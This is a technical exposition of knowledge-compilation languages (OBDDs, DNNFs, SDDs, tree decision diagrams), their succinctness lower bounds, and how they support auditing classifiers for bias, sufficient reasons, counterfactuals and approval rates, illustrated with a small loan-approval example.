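The size gap between OBDDs and lists is the easiest to see. A classifier that approves anyone with at least one of 20 favourable features has an OBDD with 20 decision nodes, but its list of accepted inputs has 1,048,575 entries, because it includes every combination of features except the one with no favourable features.

Parity shows how much larger a flat form can be than an OBDD. The function accepts an input if an odd number of its features are 1. An OBDD only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even, so it needs one node for the first feature and two for each later one. With 20 features, that makes 39 decision nodes. In a DNF, every term must include every feature, because flipping an omitted feature would turn an odd count into an even one. Each term therefore covers a single input, and the DNF needs 2¹⁹ = 524,288 terms, one for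 each odd input. (Darwiche and Marquis give twice this number in their appendix, which does not affect the conclusion.) A CNF needs just as many clauses, one for each even input.

Variable order greatly affects the size of an OBDD for the function "x₁ and y₁, or x₂ and y₂, and so on up to xₙ and yₙ". If each x comes right before its partner y, the OBDD tests x₁, then y₁ if x₁ was 1, and either accepts or moves on to the next pair. It needs 2n decision nodes, or 40 for 20 pairs. If all the x features come before all the y features, the diagram must distinguish every set of x features that could be 1, because each set leaves a different condition on the y features. There are 2ⁿ such sets, and the smallest diagram has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 decision nodes, or 2,097,150 for 20 pairs. An auditor who uses the same order for several versions of a classifier may therefore get a small diagram for one version and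 a huge one for another.

Some functions have small FBDDs but no small OBDD under any feature order. Suppose 400 features form a grid of 20 rows and 20 columns. A row passes if its number of 1s is divisible by 3, and the "row function" accepts if an odd number of rows pass. An OBDD that reads the grid row by row has to track only the remainder for the current row (three possibilities) and whether the number of passing rows so far is odd (two possibilities), so it needs at most 6 nodes per feature, or 2,400 in all. The "column function" applies the same test to columns and has an equally small OBDD that reads column by column.

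We can now add a switch feature that selects the row function when it is 1 and the column function when it is 0. An FBDD can test the switch first and then use a different order on each side, so it needs at most 4,801 nodes. An OBDD must use one order for both functions. If such an OBDD had m nodes, fixing the switch to 1 and then to 0 would give two OBDDs in the same order with at most m nodes each. Joining them with "or" would give a diagram of at most about m² nodes for "row or column". But Bova, Capelli and colleagues show in *Knowledge Compilation Meets Communication Complexity* (2016) that on an n × n grid even a d-DNNF for "row or column" needs size at least 2ᶜⁿ, for some constant c > 0 and all large n. So m must be at least about 2ᶜⁿᐟ², while the FBDD's size grows only with n².

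Darwiche and Marquis show that d-DNNFs can be exponentially smaller than FBDDs by citing a function from Darwiche's earlier work that has a small d-DNNF but whose FBDDs are all exponentially large. The decision-DNNFs that most compilers produce are closer to FBDDs. Berkholz and Micun (2026), in *Restructuring Tree Decision Diagrams*, cite an older result that every decision-DNNF has an equivalent FBDD of quasi-polynomial size. Quasi-polynomial growth, such as n to the power log n, is faster than any polynomial but much slower than exponential. For n = 1,000, n to the power log₂ n is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

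### Covering the accepted inputs with rectangles

Writing down a small circuit for a function proves that one exists, but proving that no small circuit exists takes an argument about every possible circuit. The standard method is to count combinatorial rectangles. A rectangle is a set of inputs formed by splitting the features into two groups, choosing a set of partial profiles for each group, and combining every profile in one set with every profile in the other.

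Cutting an OBDD between two variables groups its accepted inputs into rectangles, and Amarilli and colleagues use this to bound the OBDD's width. In the OBDD for version 1 of the loan classifier, a cut after income and savings gives two rectangles that cover the four accepted inputs. Applicants with exactly one of income and savings reach the node that tests for a previous default, and the diagram approves those who have none. Those approved here, 100 and 010, form the rectangle {10, 01} × {0}. Applicants with both reach "approve" whatever their credit history, which gives the rectangle {11} × {0, 1}. In general, the number of places a diagram can be in after a cut is at least the number of rectangles needed to cover its accepted inputs with that split of the variables.

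Bova and colleagues extend this idea to DNNFs. For any accepted input, they build a tree of gates called a certificate by working down from the circuit's output, picking one true branch at each or-gate and all branches at each and-gate. Decomposability ensures that no feature appears twice in the tree.

Suppose the certificates of two accepted inputs both contain a gate g. If we replace the part of the first certificate below g with the corresponding part of the second, the result is still a valid certificate. The circuit therefore also accepts the input that takes its values for the features below g from the second input and its other values from the first. So the inputs whose certificates contain g form a rectangle, with the features below g in one group and the rest in the other.

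The output gate has every feature below it, so its rectangle is the set of all accepted inputs and gives no information. The method needs balanced rectangles, in which each group contains at least a third of the features. To find one, we start at the output and repeatedly move to the branch with more features, until the current gate has between one and two thirds of all features below it. We record that gate's rectangle, replace the gate with "false", simplify the circuit and start again. Once the circuit mentions fewer than two thirds of the features, everything it still accepts fits in one final balanced rectangle. Each round removes at least one gate, so a DNNF with s gates yields at most s balanced rectangles that together cover all the accepted inputs. In a d-DNNF each accepted input has exactly one certificate, so the rectangles do not overlap.

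A function that needs many balanced rectangles to cover it therefore has no small DNNF, and one that needs many disjoint balanced rectangles has no small d-DNNF. A function that needs only a few may still have no small circuit of either kind, because the sides of the rectangles can themselves be complicated.

Some functions need an exponential number of rectangles for a particular split. One example is "(x₁ or y₁) and (x₂ or y₂) and … and (xₙ or yₙ)", with all the x features in one group and all the y features in the other. For each set S of positions, the function accepts the input whose x features are 1 exactly on S and whose y features are 1 exactly off S. There are 2ⁿ such inputs. If the inputs for two different sets S and T were in the same rectangle, the rectangle would also contain the two inputs that combine the x values of one with the y values of the other. At any position that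 belongs to only one of the sets, one of these combined inputs has a 0 for both x and y, so the function rejects it. Each of the 2ⁿ inputs therefore needs its own rectangle, so the function needs at least 2ⁿ rectangles, or 1,048,576 for 20 pairs. *Connecting Width and Structure in Knowledge Compilation (Extended Version)* (2017) uses this bound for structured DNNFs, where the tree fixes the split.

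The earlier function "x₁ and y₁, or x₂ and y₂, and so on" shows how much determinism can increase size. With the same split, n overlapping rectangles are enough, one for each pair, but far more are needed if they must be disjoint. We can write the function as a matrix with a row for each combination of x values, a column for each combination of y values, and a 1 wherever the function accepts. Each rectangle is a matrix of rank 1. If disjoint rectangles cover the accepted inputs, their matrices add up to the full matrix, so there must be at least as many rectangles as the full matrix's rank, which Bova and colleagues show is at least 2ⁿ − 1. For 20 pairs, a structured d-DNNF whose tree separates the x features from the y features therefore needs a size of at least 1,048,575, whereas a DNF needs 20 terms. Their result confirmed a conjecture by Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche.

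A tree that keeps each pair together avoids the problem. In circuits without a fixed tree, each rectangle can use a different split, so the bound must hold for every balanced split at once. Researchers in communication complexity, who study how much two people must tell each other to compute a function when each knows only half the input, had already proved such bounds. Bova and colleagues use Sauerhoff's bound for the function "row or column". The function has a DNNF of size proportional to n², built by joining the row and column diagrams with an or-gate. That gate is not deterministic, because some grids pass both tests. Sauerhoff proved that any balanced disjoint cover of the function needs exponentially many rectangles.

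### Short formulas without small DNNFs

Requiring decomposability can also make a representation exponentially larger, even for very simple formulas. In *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas*, Bova, Capelli and colleagues (2014) build CNFs from graphs, with a feature for each vertex and a clause "x or y" for each edge. If such a formula were a lending policy, each clause would require applicants to have at least one of two favourable features. In the hardest formulas, no feature appears in more than three clauses.

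The graphs are expanders, which have few edges but no bottlenecks. For any set of up to half the vertices, the number of neighbours outside the set is at least c times the size of the set, for some fixed constant c > 0. The proof has four steps:

1. Every certificate contains a gate with between a quarter and half of all the features below it.
2. Because the graph is an expander, at least cn/18 edges connect a feature x below this gate to a feature y elsewhere, and no two of these edges share a feature.
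3. For each such edge, either all accepted inputs that use the gate have x = 1, or all of them have y = 1. Otherwise one of these inputs would have x = 0 and another y = 0. Since they form a rectangle, the circuit would also accept an input with x = 0 and y = 0, which violates the clause.
4. Each gate therefore forces at least cn/18 features to be 1. Bova and colleagues show that each forced feature reduces the share of accepted inputs to at most 8/9 of what it was. One gate can then cover at most a share of (8/9)^(cn/18), so covering all accepted inputs takes at least (9/8)^(cn/18) gates.

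The exponent is small, so the bound is only useful for large formulas. With an illustrative value of c = 0.1, it guarantees only about 350 connections for 10,000 features, which is less than the size of the formula. For 100,000 features, it guarantees more than 10²⁸ connections. The smallest DNNFs may be much larger than the bound.

In 2016 Bova and colleagues gave a second family, based on a theorem by Jukna and Schnitger. Its features are the possible edges of a graph with n vertices, and the function rejects any graph containing a triangle from a particular collection of about n² triangles. A CNF needs only one clause per triangle, requiring at least one of its three edges to be missing. Every DNNF for the function has size at least 2^(cn²) for some constant c > 0. *Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF* (2025) proves further DNNF lower bounds using a game in which a player must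 build a rectangle around a given accepted input.

These bounds hold whether or not P equals NP, because they concern the size of the circuit, not the time needed to find it. If P equaled NP, a program could test the consistency of these CNFs directly in polynomial time, but it still could not write them as small DNNFs.

The graph formulas also strengthen some entries in the transformation table. The negation of such a formula is a DNF with terms such as "not x and not y", and every DNF is a DNNF. Negating this DNNF gives back the graph formula, so negation can make a small DNNF exponentially larger. Bova and colleagues could therefore remove the condition "unless P = NP" from the entry for negation.

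The same formulas make the result for conjunction unconditional. When each vertex has at most three edges, we can sort the edges into four groups in which no two edges share a vertex. The clauses in each group share no features, so their conjunction has a small OBDD. The conjunction of the four groups is the whole formula, which has no small DNNF. If a method could always conjoin two circuits with only polynomial growth, using it three times would give a small circuit for the formula. So no such method exists for DNNFs, d-DNNFs, FBDDs or OBDDs with arbitrary orders.

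### Changes to the 2002 map

In 2002, several negative results depended on the assumption that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse. This hierarchy is a series of complexity classes built on top of NP and coNP, and most researchers believe its levels are all different. Darwiche and Marquis relied on an earlier theorem that, under this assumption, not every CNF has a small compiled form that supports fast clausal entailment. They also left a few entries open. The table below shows the conditional and open entries.

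| Is this language at least as succinct… | …as this one? | In 2002 | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNNF | NNF, CNF | no, unless the hierarchy collapses | no (2014) |
| DNNF | Prime implicates | open | no (2014) |
| d-DNNF | NNF, CNF | no, unless the hierarchy collapses | no (2014) |
| d-DNNF | Prime implicates | open | no (2014) |
| d-DNNF | DNNF | no, unless the hierarchy collapses | no (2016) |
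| d-DNNF | DNF | no, unless the hierarchy collapses | no unconditional proof by 2016 |
| d-DNNF | Prime implicants | open | open in 2016 |
| Prime implicates | List of accepted inputs | open | no, by the example below |

Each graph formula already lists all its prime implicates, which determines both entries for prime implicates. For these formulas, the prime implicates form is exponentially smaller than any DNNF and supports more queries.

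A function represented by a list of only 20 accepted inputs can have more than a million prime implicates. Suppose there are 40 features in 20 pairs, and the function accepts 20 inputs, one for each pair, with 1s in that pair and 0s everywhere else. A clause that joins one feature from each pair with "or" is true for every accepted input. Dropping any feature would make it false for one of them, so the clause is a prime implicate. There are 2²⁰ ways to choose the features, and each gives a different prime implicate.

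The two remaining entries concern how much size determinism adds when the starting point is a DNF. "Row or column" does not help, because its compact form is a many-layered DNNF, not a DNF. Bova and colleagues hoped their method would help with the remaining questions, but the later results below concern tree-based languages and do not settle either entry.

### SDDs and structured d-DNNFs

The 2002 map does not include SDDs, which Darwiche introduced in 2011. They are at least as succinct as OBDDs, but for several years the largest proven gap was quasi-polynomial. Bova then proved an exponential gap in *SDDs Are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs*. An important example of this gap is the hidden weighted bit function, which counts the 1s in its input and returns the value of the feature at that position. It accepts 1011 because the input has three 1s and its third feature is 1. It rejects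 1101, which also has three 1s but has a 0 in third place.

A structured d-DNNF can have a separate branch for each possible count, with a small OBDD in each that checks both the count and the relevant feature. No input has two different counts, so the branches never overlap. As Capelli and colleagues note, Bova showed that an SDD can also compute this function with size proportional to n³. A single OBDD for the whole function must distinguish exponentially many cases halfway through the input, because the remaining features can still change which of the earlier ones matters.

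SDDs lose some of this advantage when they must be in canonical form, which is unique for each function and tree. Capelli and colleagues note that the canonical SDD can be exponentially larger than the smallest equivalent SDD. Joining two canonical SDDs with "and" can also cause exponential growth if the result must be canonical.

Structured d-DNNFs drop some of the restrictions on SDDs but keep the tree. Beame and Liew (2015), in *New Limits for Knowledge Compilation and Applications to Exact Model Counting*, related the size of SDDs to communication complexity and asked whether structured d-DNNFs are more succinct. Vinall-Smeeth showed that they are in *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation* (2024). For every size s, there is a function with a structured d-DNNF of size s whose negation needs a structured DNNF of size about s to the power log s, ignoring smaller factors in the exponent.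 SDDs can be negated in polynomial time, and every SDD is a structured d-DNNF, so a small SDD for the function would give a small structured d-DNNF for its negation, contradicting the lower bound.

The proof starts with a function that has about 2ᵏ non-overlapping terms but whose rejected inputs need about 2 to the power k² rectangles for one particular split. Vinall-Smeeth adds features that rearrange the others, so that the function stays hard for every balanced split. Non-overlapping terms give a small structured d-DNNF for any tree. With s = 2ᵏ, the rectangle bound is s to the power log s. For a circuit of about a million gates (2²⁰), this is roughly 2⁴⁰⁰, but the formula ignores some factors, so the number only illustrates the growth.

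The paper also shows that structured d-DNNFs do not support disjunction or forgetting a single variable in polynomial time. It leaves open whether their size advantage over SDDs is ever fully exponential. The lower bound relies on the fixed tree, so it does not rule out small negations for d-DNNFs in general.

### Tree decision diagrams

Tree decision diagrams (TDDs) have a unique minimal form, as OBDDs do, but use a tree in place of the variable order. Bova and Szeider described the underlying canonical forms in *Circuit Treewidth, Sentential Decision, and Query Compilation* (2017), and Capelli and colleagues developed them into a language in 2026. TDDs support the same transformations as fixed-order OBDDs and the same queries as structured d-DNNFs.

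Fixing the values of the features below a point in the tree leaves a function of the other features. A minimal TDD has exactly one node at that point for each different function that can result, excluding the function that always rejects. For parity, fixing any proper subset of the features can leave only two functions, one that accepts odd counts and one that accepts even counts, so the TDD is small for every tree.

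The method works well for CNFs with low treewidth. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, and here the graph connects two features if they share a clause. A CNF of treewidth k has a TDD with at most 2ᵏ nodes at each point of a suitable tree. Capelli and colleagues use this bound to show that TDDs can be much smaller than OBDDs. Razgon had found CNFs with n features and treewidth proportional to log n for which every OBDD has size at least n^(c log n), where c is a constant. These CNFs have TDDs of polynomial size.

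Capelli and colleagues asked whether the gap could be exponential, and Berkholz and Micun proved within months that it cannot. They turn a TDD over n features into an OBDD by working up the tree. At each branching point, they put the OBDD for the larger group of features on top and attach copies of the OBDD for the smaller group below it. If the TDD has at most w nodes at each point, w copies are enough. The copied group contains at most half the features at that point, so copies can be nested only about log n times. The final OBDD's size is at most proportional to (√n · w)^(log₂ n + 2), which is quasi-polynomial when w is polynomial in n.

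TDDs are closer to OBDDs than to SDDs in succinctness. The hidden weighted bit function has an SDD of size proportional to n³, but Capelli and colleagues show that its TDDs are exponentially large. Conversely, every TDD has an equivalent SDD whose size is at most proportional to the square of the TDD's size, although the SDD may need a different tree.

A program can test two TDDs for equivalence in polynomial time even if they use different trees. Berkholz and Micun give an algorithm that rebuilds a TDD for a new tree in time polynomial in the sizes of the old and new diagrams. The test rebuilds one TDD for the other's tree and stops if it grows too large, since that already proves the two are different. The same method can compare a TDD with a structured d-DNNF on another tree. An auditor could therefore check whether two versions of a classifier are identical even if their developers compiled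 them with different trees. No such test is known for two SDDs or two structured d-DNNFs on different trees.

Berkholz and Micun report that a TDD-based program did well for its type in the 2026 Model Counting Competition. They leave open whether any tree-based language can have minimal canonical forms, as OBDDs and TDDs do, and still be exponentially more succinct than OBDDs.

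## Building audit checks from basic operations

Auditors can build many useful checks beyond the map's eight queries by combining queries with transformations. Audemard and colleagues describe 14 such checks and, for each, identify operations that are enough to answer it in polynomial time. On unrestricted circuits, none of the 14 can be answered in polynomial time unless P = NP.

The table below covers checks for whether something ever happens, or for why one applicant got a particular decision. The third column gives the most succinct language in the DNNF family known to suffice for each check, assuming a circuit for approval whose only variables are the input features. The last column gives the answers for version 1 of the loan classifier.

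| Check | Operations needed | Language that suffices | Version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a feature mandatory or forbidden for approval? | Conditioning, consistency | DNNF | No feature is either |
| Does a feature ever matter? | Conditioning, equivalence | Structured d-DNNF, or d-DNNF with a randomised test | All three matter |
| Is approval monotone in a feature? | Conditioning, sentential entailment | Structured d-DNNF | Yes for income and savings |
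| What is one sufficient reason for an approval? | Conditioning, validity | d-DNNF | For 111: income and savings |
| What is one sufficient reason for a rejection? | Conditioning, consistency | DNNF | For 001: no savings and a default |
| How far is a rejected applicant from approval? | Minimization | DNNF | For 001: two changes |
| How far is an approved applicant from rejection? | Counting by distance | d-DNNF | For 110: two changes |

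The first check is whether a feature is mandatory, meaning every approved applicant has it, or forbidden, meaning none does. Both are tests of clausal entailment with a one-literal clause. Savings are mandatory in version 2 but not in version 1, which approves applicant 100, who has no savings. A feature is mandatory for rejection if every applicant without it is approved. To test this, the auditor checks whether the circuit is valid when the feature is set to absent, which requires a d-DNNF.

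### Features that never matter and features that only help

The auditor checks whether a feature ever matters by fixing it to 0, then to 1, and testing whether the two resulting circuits are equivalent. In version 1, C = 1 leaves "A and B", while C = 0 leaves "A or B". These give different results for applicants with exactly one of income and savings, so credit history matters.

Approval is monotone in a feature if gaining that feature never turns an approval into a rejection. This holds exactly when the circuit with the feature fixed to 0 entails the circuit with it fixed to 1. Fixing income to 0 gives "B and not C", which entails "B or not C", the result of fixing it to 1, so gaining a stable income never leads to a rejection. For a previous default, the entailment is reversed. Fixing it to 1 gives "A and B", which entails "A or B", the result of fixing it to 0, so having a default never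 turns a rejection into an approval.

On d-DNNFs, these two checks are exactly as hard as the queries they use. Take any two d-DNNFs g and h that do not mention a feature x, and build the circuit

(not x and g) or (x and h).

If g and h are d-DNNFs that do not mention x, the circuit "(not x and g) or (x and h)" is also a d-DNNF, with only six more connections than g and h together. Its new and-gates are decomposable because x does not appear in g or h, and its new or-gate is deterministic because x and "not x" cannot both be true. Fixing x = 0 gives g, and fixing x = 1 gives h. The circuit therefore ignores x exactly when g and h are equivalent, and it is monotone in x exactly when g entails h. So a fast method for checking whether a d-DNNF ignores x would also be a fast test for equivalence, and a fast method for checking monotonicity in x would also be a fast test for entailment.

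As with equivalence, therefore, nobody knows a deterministic polynomial-time method for checking whether a protected attribute ever matters in a d-DNNF, but the test with random numbers works. For version 1 with a = 2 and b = 3 in the field of 101 elements, setting c = 0 gives 100 and setting c = 1 gives 6. The results differ, so credit history certainly matters. When the two results agree, the test concludes that the attribute never matters, with the same small chance of error as in the equivalence test.

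Checking monotonicity is hard on FBDDs, decision diagrams that test each feature at most once on a path, because sentential entailment is hard on them and the same construction turns two FBDDs into one. The random-number test for equivalence does not work for entailment. Testing whether g entails h would require comparing "g and h" with g, and multiplying the two polynomials creates squares, which the equivalence test cannot handle.

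Both checks are easy on a single OBDD because both circuits come from the same diagram and share its variable order. The map's "no" for entailment between OBDDs applies to diagrams with different orders. Structured d-DNNFs support both checks for a similar reason, since conditioning leaves the tree unchanged. A minimal OBDD tests exactly the features its function depends on, so the auditor can see directly whether a feature matters. *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) used compiled decision diagrams to verify classifiers before Audemard and colleagues extended the approach to other languages.

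### Protected attributes and proxies

*Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (2021) uses a definition of bias based on protected features, such as gender or age. A decision is biased if changing only protected features would change the decision, and a classifier is biased if it makes at least one biased decision.

To check a single decision, the auditor fixes all the unprotected features and tests whether the remaining circuit is valid (for an approval) or inconsistent (for a rejection). A d-DNNF is enough for either test. Suppose a law made credit history a protected feature. Version 1's approval of applicant 100 would then be biased because it rejects 101, but its approval of 110 would be unbiased because it also approves 111.

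To check the whole classifier, the auditor tests whether each protected feature ever affects the decision. Testing them one at a time is enough. If two applicants differ only in protected features but get different decisions, changing those features one by one turns the first applicant into the second, and at least one of the changes must flip the decision. Programs often encode an attribute that has several values as one yes/no feature per value, so changing just one of these features would describe a person with two values or none. For these attributes, the auditor should instead fix the whole group of features to the code for each value and compare the resulting circuits.

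A classifier can pass this test and still discriminate through correlated features. Suppose none of the applicants has a previous default, so version 1 approves everyone with income or savings. If 80% of one ethnic group and 50% of another have at least one of these, their approval rates are 80% and 50%, although the classifier has no feature for ethnicity. In the extreme case where postcode matches ethnicity exactly, a classifier that uses only postcode would treat real applicants just as one that uses only ethnicity does, but only the postcode classifier would pass the test.

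Restricting the test to realistic applicants does not solve this problem. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) describes recent work on explanations that account for which inputs are possible. But if postcode determines ethnicity, no two possible applicants differ only in ethnicity, so both classifiers would pass. The test checks whether otherwise identical applicants get the same decision. To measure differences between groups, an auditor also needs to know how common each profile is in each group.

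### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a minimal set of an applicant's feature values that fixes the decision whatever the other features are. To find one, a program starts with all the applicant's values and considers them one by one. It drops a value if the remaining ones still guarantee the decision, and keeps it otherwise. Here is the procedure for applicant 111, whom version 1 approves:

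| Value considered | Other values still fixed | Do they guarantee approval? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | B = 1, C = 1 | No, version 1 rejects 011 | keep |
| B = 1 | A = 1, C = 1 | No, version 1 rejects 101 | keep |
| C = 1 | A = 1, B = 1 | Yes | drop |

The sufficient reason is "income and savings". One pass is enough because fixing fewer values never strengthens the guarantee, so a value the program has kept cannot become unnecessary after it drops others.

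The order in which the program considers the values can change which reason it returns. Applicant 110 has three sufficient reasons: "income and savings", "income and no default", and "savings and no default". If the program considers income first, it drops income and returns "savings and no default". If it considers default first, it returns "income and savings". All three reasons are correct, so a lender could choose the order that gives the explanation it prefers.

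The result is also not always the shortest reason. Suppose a classifier approves anyone who has either P or all of Q, R and S. If an applicant has all four and the program considers P first, it drops P and returns Q, R and S, although P alone would be enough.

Audemard and colleagues' conditions for this method include forgetting, which d-DNNFs do not support. Huang, Izza and colleagues nevertheless showed in *Tractable Explanations for d-DNNF Classifiers* (2022) that a d-DNNF is enough. In *Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages* (2021), the same researchers reduced the requirements to conditioning, consistency and validity. The program tests validity to explain an approval and consistency to explain a rejection. If the auditor has one circuit for approvals and another for rejections, DNNFs are enough, because a set of values guarantees approval exactly when it makes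 the rejection circuit inconsistent. However, one DNNF may be exponentially larger than the other.

The same procedure finds contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features whose values could be changed to flip the decision. For applicant 111, income alone is one such set and savings alone is another. Contrastive explanations are the minimal sets that share a feature with every sufficient reason, and vice versa, so each kind of explanation determines the other.

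### Listing every reason

A complete list of sufficient reasons would prevent a lender from picking a convenient one. The list can be exponentially long even for a decision tree, so a fair test of a listing algorithm is whether its running time is polynomial in the combined size of the classifier and the list.

The difficulty is easiest to see on a decision tree. Each path to a rejection conflicts with an approved applicant's values on at least one feature. A set of the applicant's values guarantees approval exactly when it includes a conflicting feature's value from every such path. Suppose version 1 is a tree that tests income, then savings, then credit history if needed. Three paths end in rejection, and they conflict with applicant 110 on {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. The minimal sets that share a feature with all three are these same sets, so they are the applicant's sufficient reasons.

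Finding all such minimal sets for an arbitrary collection is called the hypergraph transversal problem. In *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits*, de Colnet and Marquis (2023) write that whether this problem has an output-polynomial algorithm is a long-standing open question. They prove that a method for listing all sufficient reasons in output-polynomial time, from either decision trees or OBDDs, would provide such an algorithm. A quasi-polynomial method for listing them is available for decision trees.

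Listing the minimal terms that guarantee approval is easier when they can apply to any applicant than when they must apply to a particular one. De Colnet and Marquis give an algorithm for decision-DNNFs that produces k of these general terms in time polynomial in k and the size of the circuit. It works because a part of the circuit never has more such terms than the whole. For a single applicant, a part can have more sufficient reasons than the whole, so a program that works up from the parts may build many reasons that it later has to discard. Filtering the general list doesn't solve this, since most of its terms may apply only to other applicants.

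A program can use a satisfiability (SAT) solver to search for the next explanation. In Huang and colleagues' method, the solver finds a set of features that earlier explanations do not rule out. If the applicant's values for these features guarantee the decision, deletion reduces the set to a new sufficient reason. Otherwise, the features outside the set contain a new contrastive explanation. Each explanation takes one call to the solver. Huang and colleagues tested this on classifiers trained on 11 datasets. The slowest complete listing for an applicant took 0.193 seconds on a d-DNNF and 0.016 seconds on an SDD, but the classifiers were small, with at most 484 d-DNNF nodes.

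An auditor can also avoid the list by asking for a single formula. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) describes the "complete reason" for a decision, which is the weakest condition that guarantees the decision and combines only the applicant's own values with "and" and "or". For applicant 110, the complete reason is "at least two of income, savings and no default". A program can compute it from an OBDD in linear time.

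For numeric features, Darwiche recommends a more general and informative version of the complete reason, which can refer to ranges wider than the applicant's own. In one example, a decision tree tests age and body mass index (BMI), and outputs "yes" for a 42-year-old with a BMI of 28. The complete reason contains only the person's own ranges, "at least 40 with a BMI from 27 to 30". The more general reason is "at least 18 with a BMI of at least 27, or at least 40 with a BMI of at least 25".

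### Nearest counterfactuals and robustness

A rejected applicant may want to know what would have led to approval. A nearest counterfactual is an input that gets the other decision and differs from the applicant's in as few features as possible. The number of features that differ is the robustness of the decision.

For a rejected applicant, one pass through a DNNF finds this number. The program gives each literal a value of 0 if it matches the applicant and 1 if it does not. It adds the values at and-gates and takes the lowest value at or-gates. For applicant 001, each of the three terms in version 1's formula has a value of 2, so approval takes two changes. The nearest approved profiles are 111, 100 and 010. The addition is correct because decomposability ensures that no feature is counted twice. Determinism is unnecessary because reaching the same input through two branches does not affect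 the minimum.

Some changes are more realistic than others. The program can penalize less realistic changes more heavily, or use conditioning to hold fixed the features that an applicant cannot change, such as a past default.

On an OBDD, the calculation works for both decisions. Let r(v) be the smallest number of changes that leads from node v to the opposite decision. It is 0 at a leaf with the opposite decision and infinite at a leaf with the applicant's own decision. At any other node,

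r(v) = min(r(s), 1 + r(t)),

where s is the node that the applicant's value leads to and t is the node at the other exit. These are the values for version 1's diagram:

| Node | Feature tested | r for applicant 110 | r for applicant 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | C (default) | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | B (savings) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | B (savings) | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | A (income) | 2 | 1 |

Applicant 110 would stay approved after any single change. Applicant 111 would lose the loan by losing either income or savings.

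This is harder with a d-DNNF for approvals, because the nearest counterfactual to an approved applicant is a rejected input, and nobody knows whether d-DNNFs can always be negated in polynomial time. Counting avoids the need to negate. The program runs the usual counting pass, but gives each literal the value 1 if it matches the applicant and a symbol t if it does not. A feature missing from a branch contributes a factor of 1 + t instead of 2. For applicant 110, version 1's d-DNNF gives 1 + 3t, so the classifier approves the applicant and all three profiles at distance 1. It approves none of the three at distance 2, so the robustness is 2.

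### Variables for internal wires

Compiled circuits often contain variables other than the input features. In Audemard and colleagues' encoding of a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, extra variables record how each tree votes on each class. To get a circuit over the input features alone, a program must forget these variables, but d-DNNFs do not support forgetting in general.

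Some checks work without this step. The inputs determine every internal value, so each approved profile corresponds to exactly one accepted combination of input and internal values. Suppose a circuit for version 1 has an extra variable w that records whether the applicant has both income and savings. It accepts four combinations of A, B, C and w: 0100, 1000, 1101 and 1111. The count is still 4, the consistency check gives the same result, and an auditor can list the approved profiles by deleting the last digit of each combination.

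Validity and implicant tests, however, can give wrong answers. Income and savings guarantee approval, but if the auditor fixes A = 1 and B = 1, the circuit still rejects the combinations with w = 0, because that is the wrong value for w. The auditor can instead count the combinations the circuit accepts. There are two, and there are two possible applicants with income and savings, so both get approval.

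Testing whether a feature matters does require forgetting, since an internal value may change with the feature even when the decision does not. Audemard and colleagues note that decision-DNNFs allow this when the inputs determine the forgotten variables. The program replaces each decision node for an internal variable with an ordinary or-gate that has the same two branches. The new gate is deterministic because each input determines the variable's value and so satisfies at most one branch. Forgetting income from the loan classifier broke determinism because savings and credit history do not determine income.

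### Questions that combine several checks

*Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* also introduces FOIL, a language for asking questions about classifiers in first-order logic. Its two basic conditions are that the classifier accepts a full profile and that one profile fills in open features of another. An auditor can combine these with "and", "or" and "not", and apply "for every" and "there exists" to full and partial profiles, which is enough to define sufficient reasons and biased decisions.

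Simple conditions can combine into a hard question. An approval is stable if no single change would reverse it, that is, if its robustness is at least 2. Checking one applicant takes n + 1 runs of the classifier. But *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* proves that deciding whether any completion of a partial profile has a stable approval is NP-hard, even on decision trees and OBDDs. In version 1, only applicant 110 has a stable approval, so nobody with a previous default has one.

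The transformation table helps explain this for OBDDs. An approval is stable if the classifier accepts the applicant and all n profiles that differ from the applicant in one feature. For each feature, a program can build an OBDD for "the classifier accepts this applicant with the feature flipped" by swapping the two exits of every node that tests that feature. Some approval is stable exactly when the original OBDD and these n new ones, which all have the same variable order, accept a common input. Joining n + 1 OBDDs with "and" can produce an exponentially large OBDD.

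Restricting the queries makes them easier to answer. One restricted version of FOIL uses only "there exists", but adds tests for whether a partial profile guarantees approval or rejection. Its queries, and combinations of them using "and", "or" and "not", can be answered in polynomial time on decision trees and OBDDs. Such queries can check whether a given set of values is a sufficient reason. In experiments on 24 decision trees with up to 350 features and 1,000 leaves, none of 60 random queries took more than 2.5 seconds.

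Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) show in *ExplAIner* that unrestricted FOIL is much harder to evaluate. For every level of the polynomial hierarchy, there is a fixed FOIL query that is at least as hard to evaluate on decision trees as any problem in that level. They also prove that FOIL cannot express whether a sufficient reason is the smallest possible.

Their replacement language, also called ExplAIner, can compare how many features two partial profiles fix, but limits how an auditor can combine conditions. With these limits, any fixed query takes a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, provided the classifier is in a language with fast tests for guaranteed approval and guaranteed rejection, such as d-DNNF. Arenas and colleagues also define a related language, Opt-FOIL, for computing explanations. It can find a smallest sufficient reason or a nearest counterfactual with a polynomial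 number of SAT calls.

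## Counting questions: approval rates, group gaps and attributions

A single approved applicant proves that a classifier sometimes approves, but nobody knows an equally short proof of how many applicants it approves. If an auditor lists four applicants whom version 1 approves, this proves the count is at least four, but the auditor still has to rule out a fifth. Counting approvals is therefore usually harder than checking whether there are any. For example, DNNFs and both prime forms in the query table allow fast consistency tests but not fast counting.

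### Approval rates by group

A program finds a group's approval rate by conditioning the circuit on membership of the group, counting the accepted inputs that remain and dividing by the number of profiles in the group. Version 1 approves 3 of the 4 profiles without a previous default (C = 0), namely 010, 100 and 110, and 1 of the 4 profiles with one (C = 1), namely 111. If all profiles are equally common, the approval rates are 3/4 and 1/4. Computing both rates on a d-DNNF takes two runs of the counting pass.

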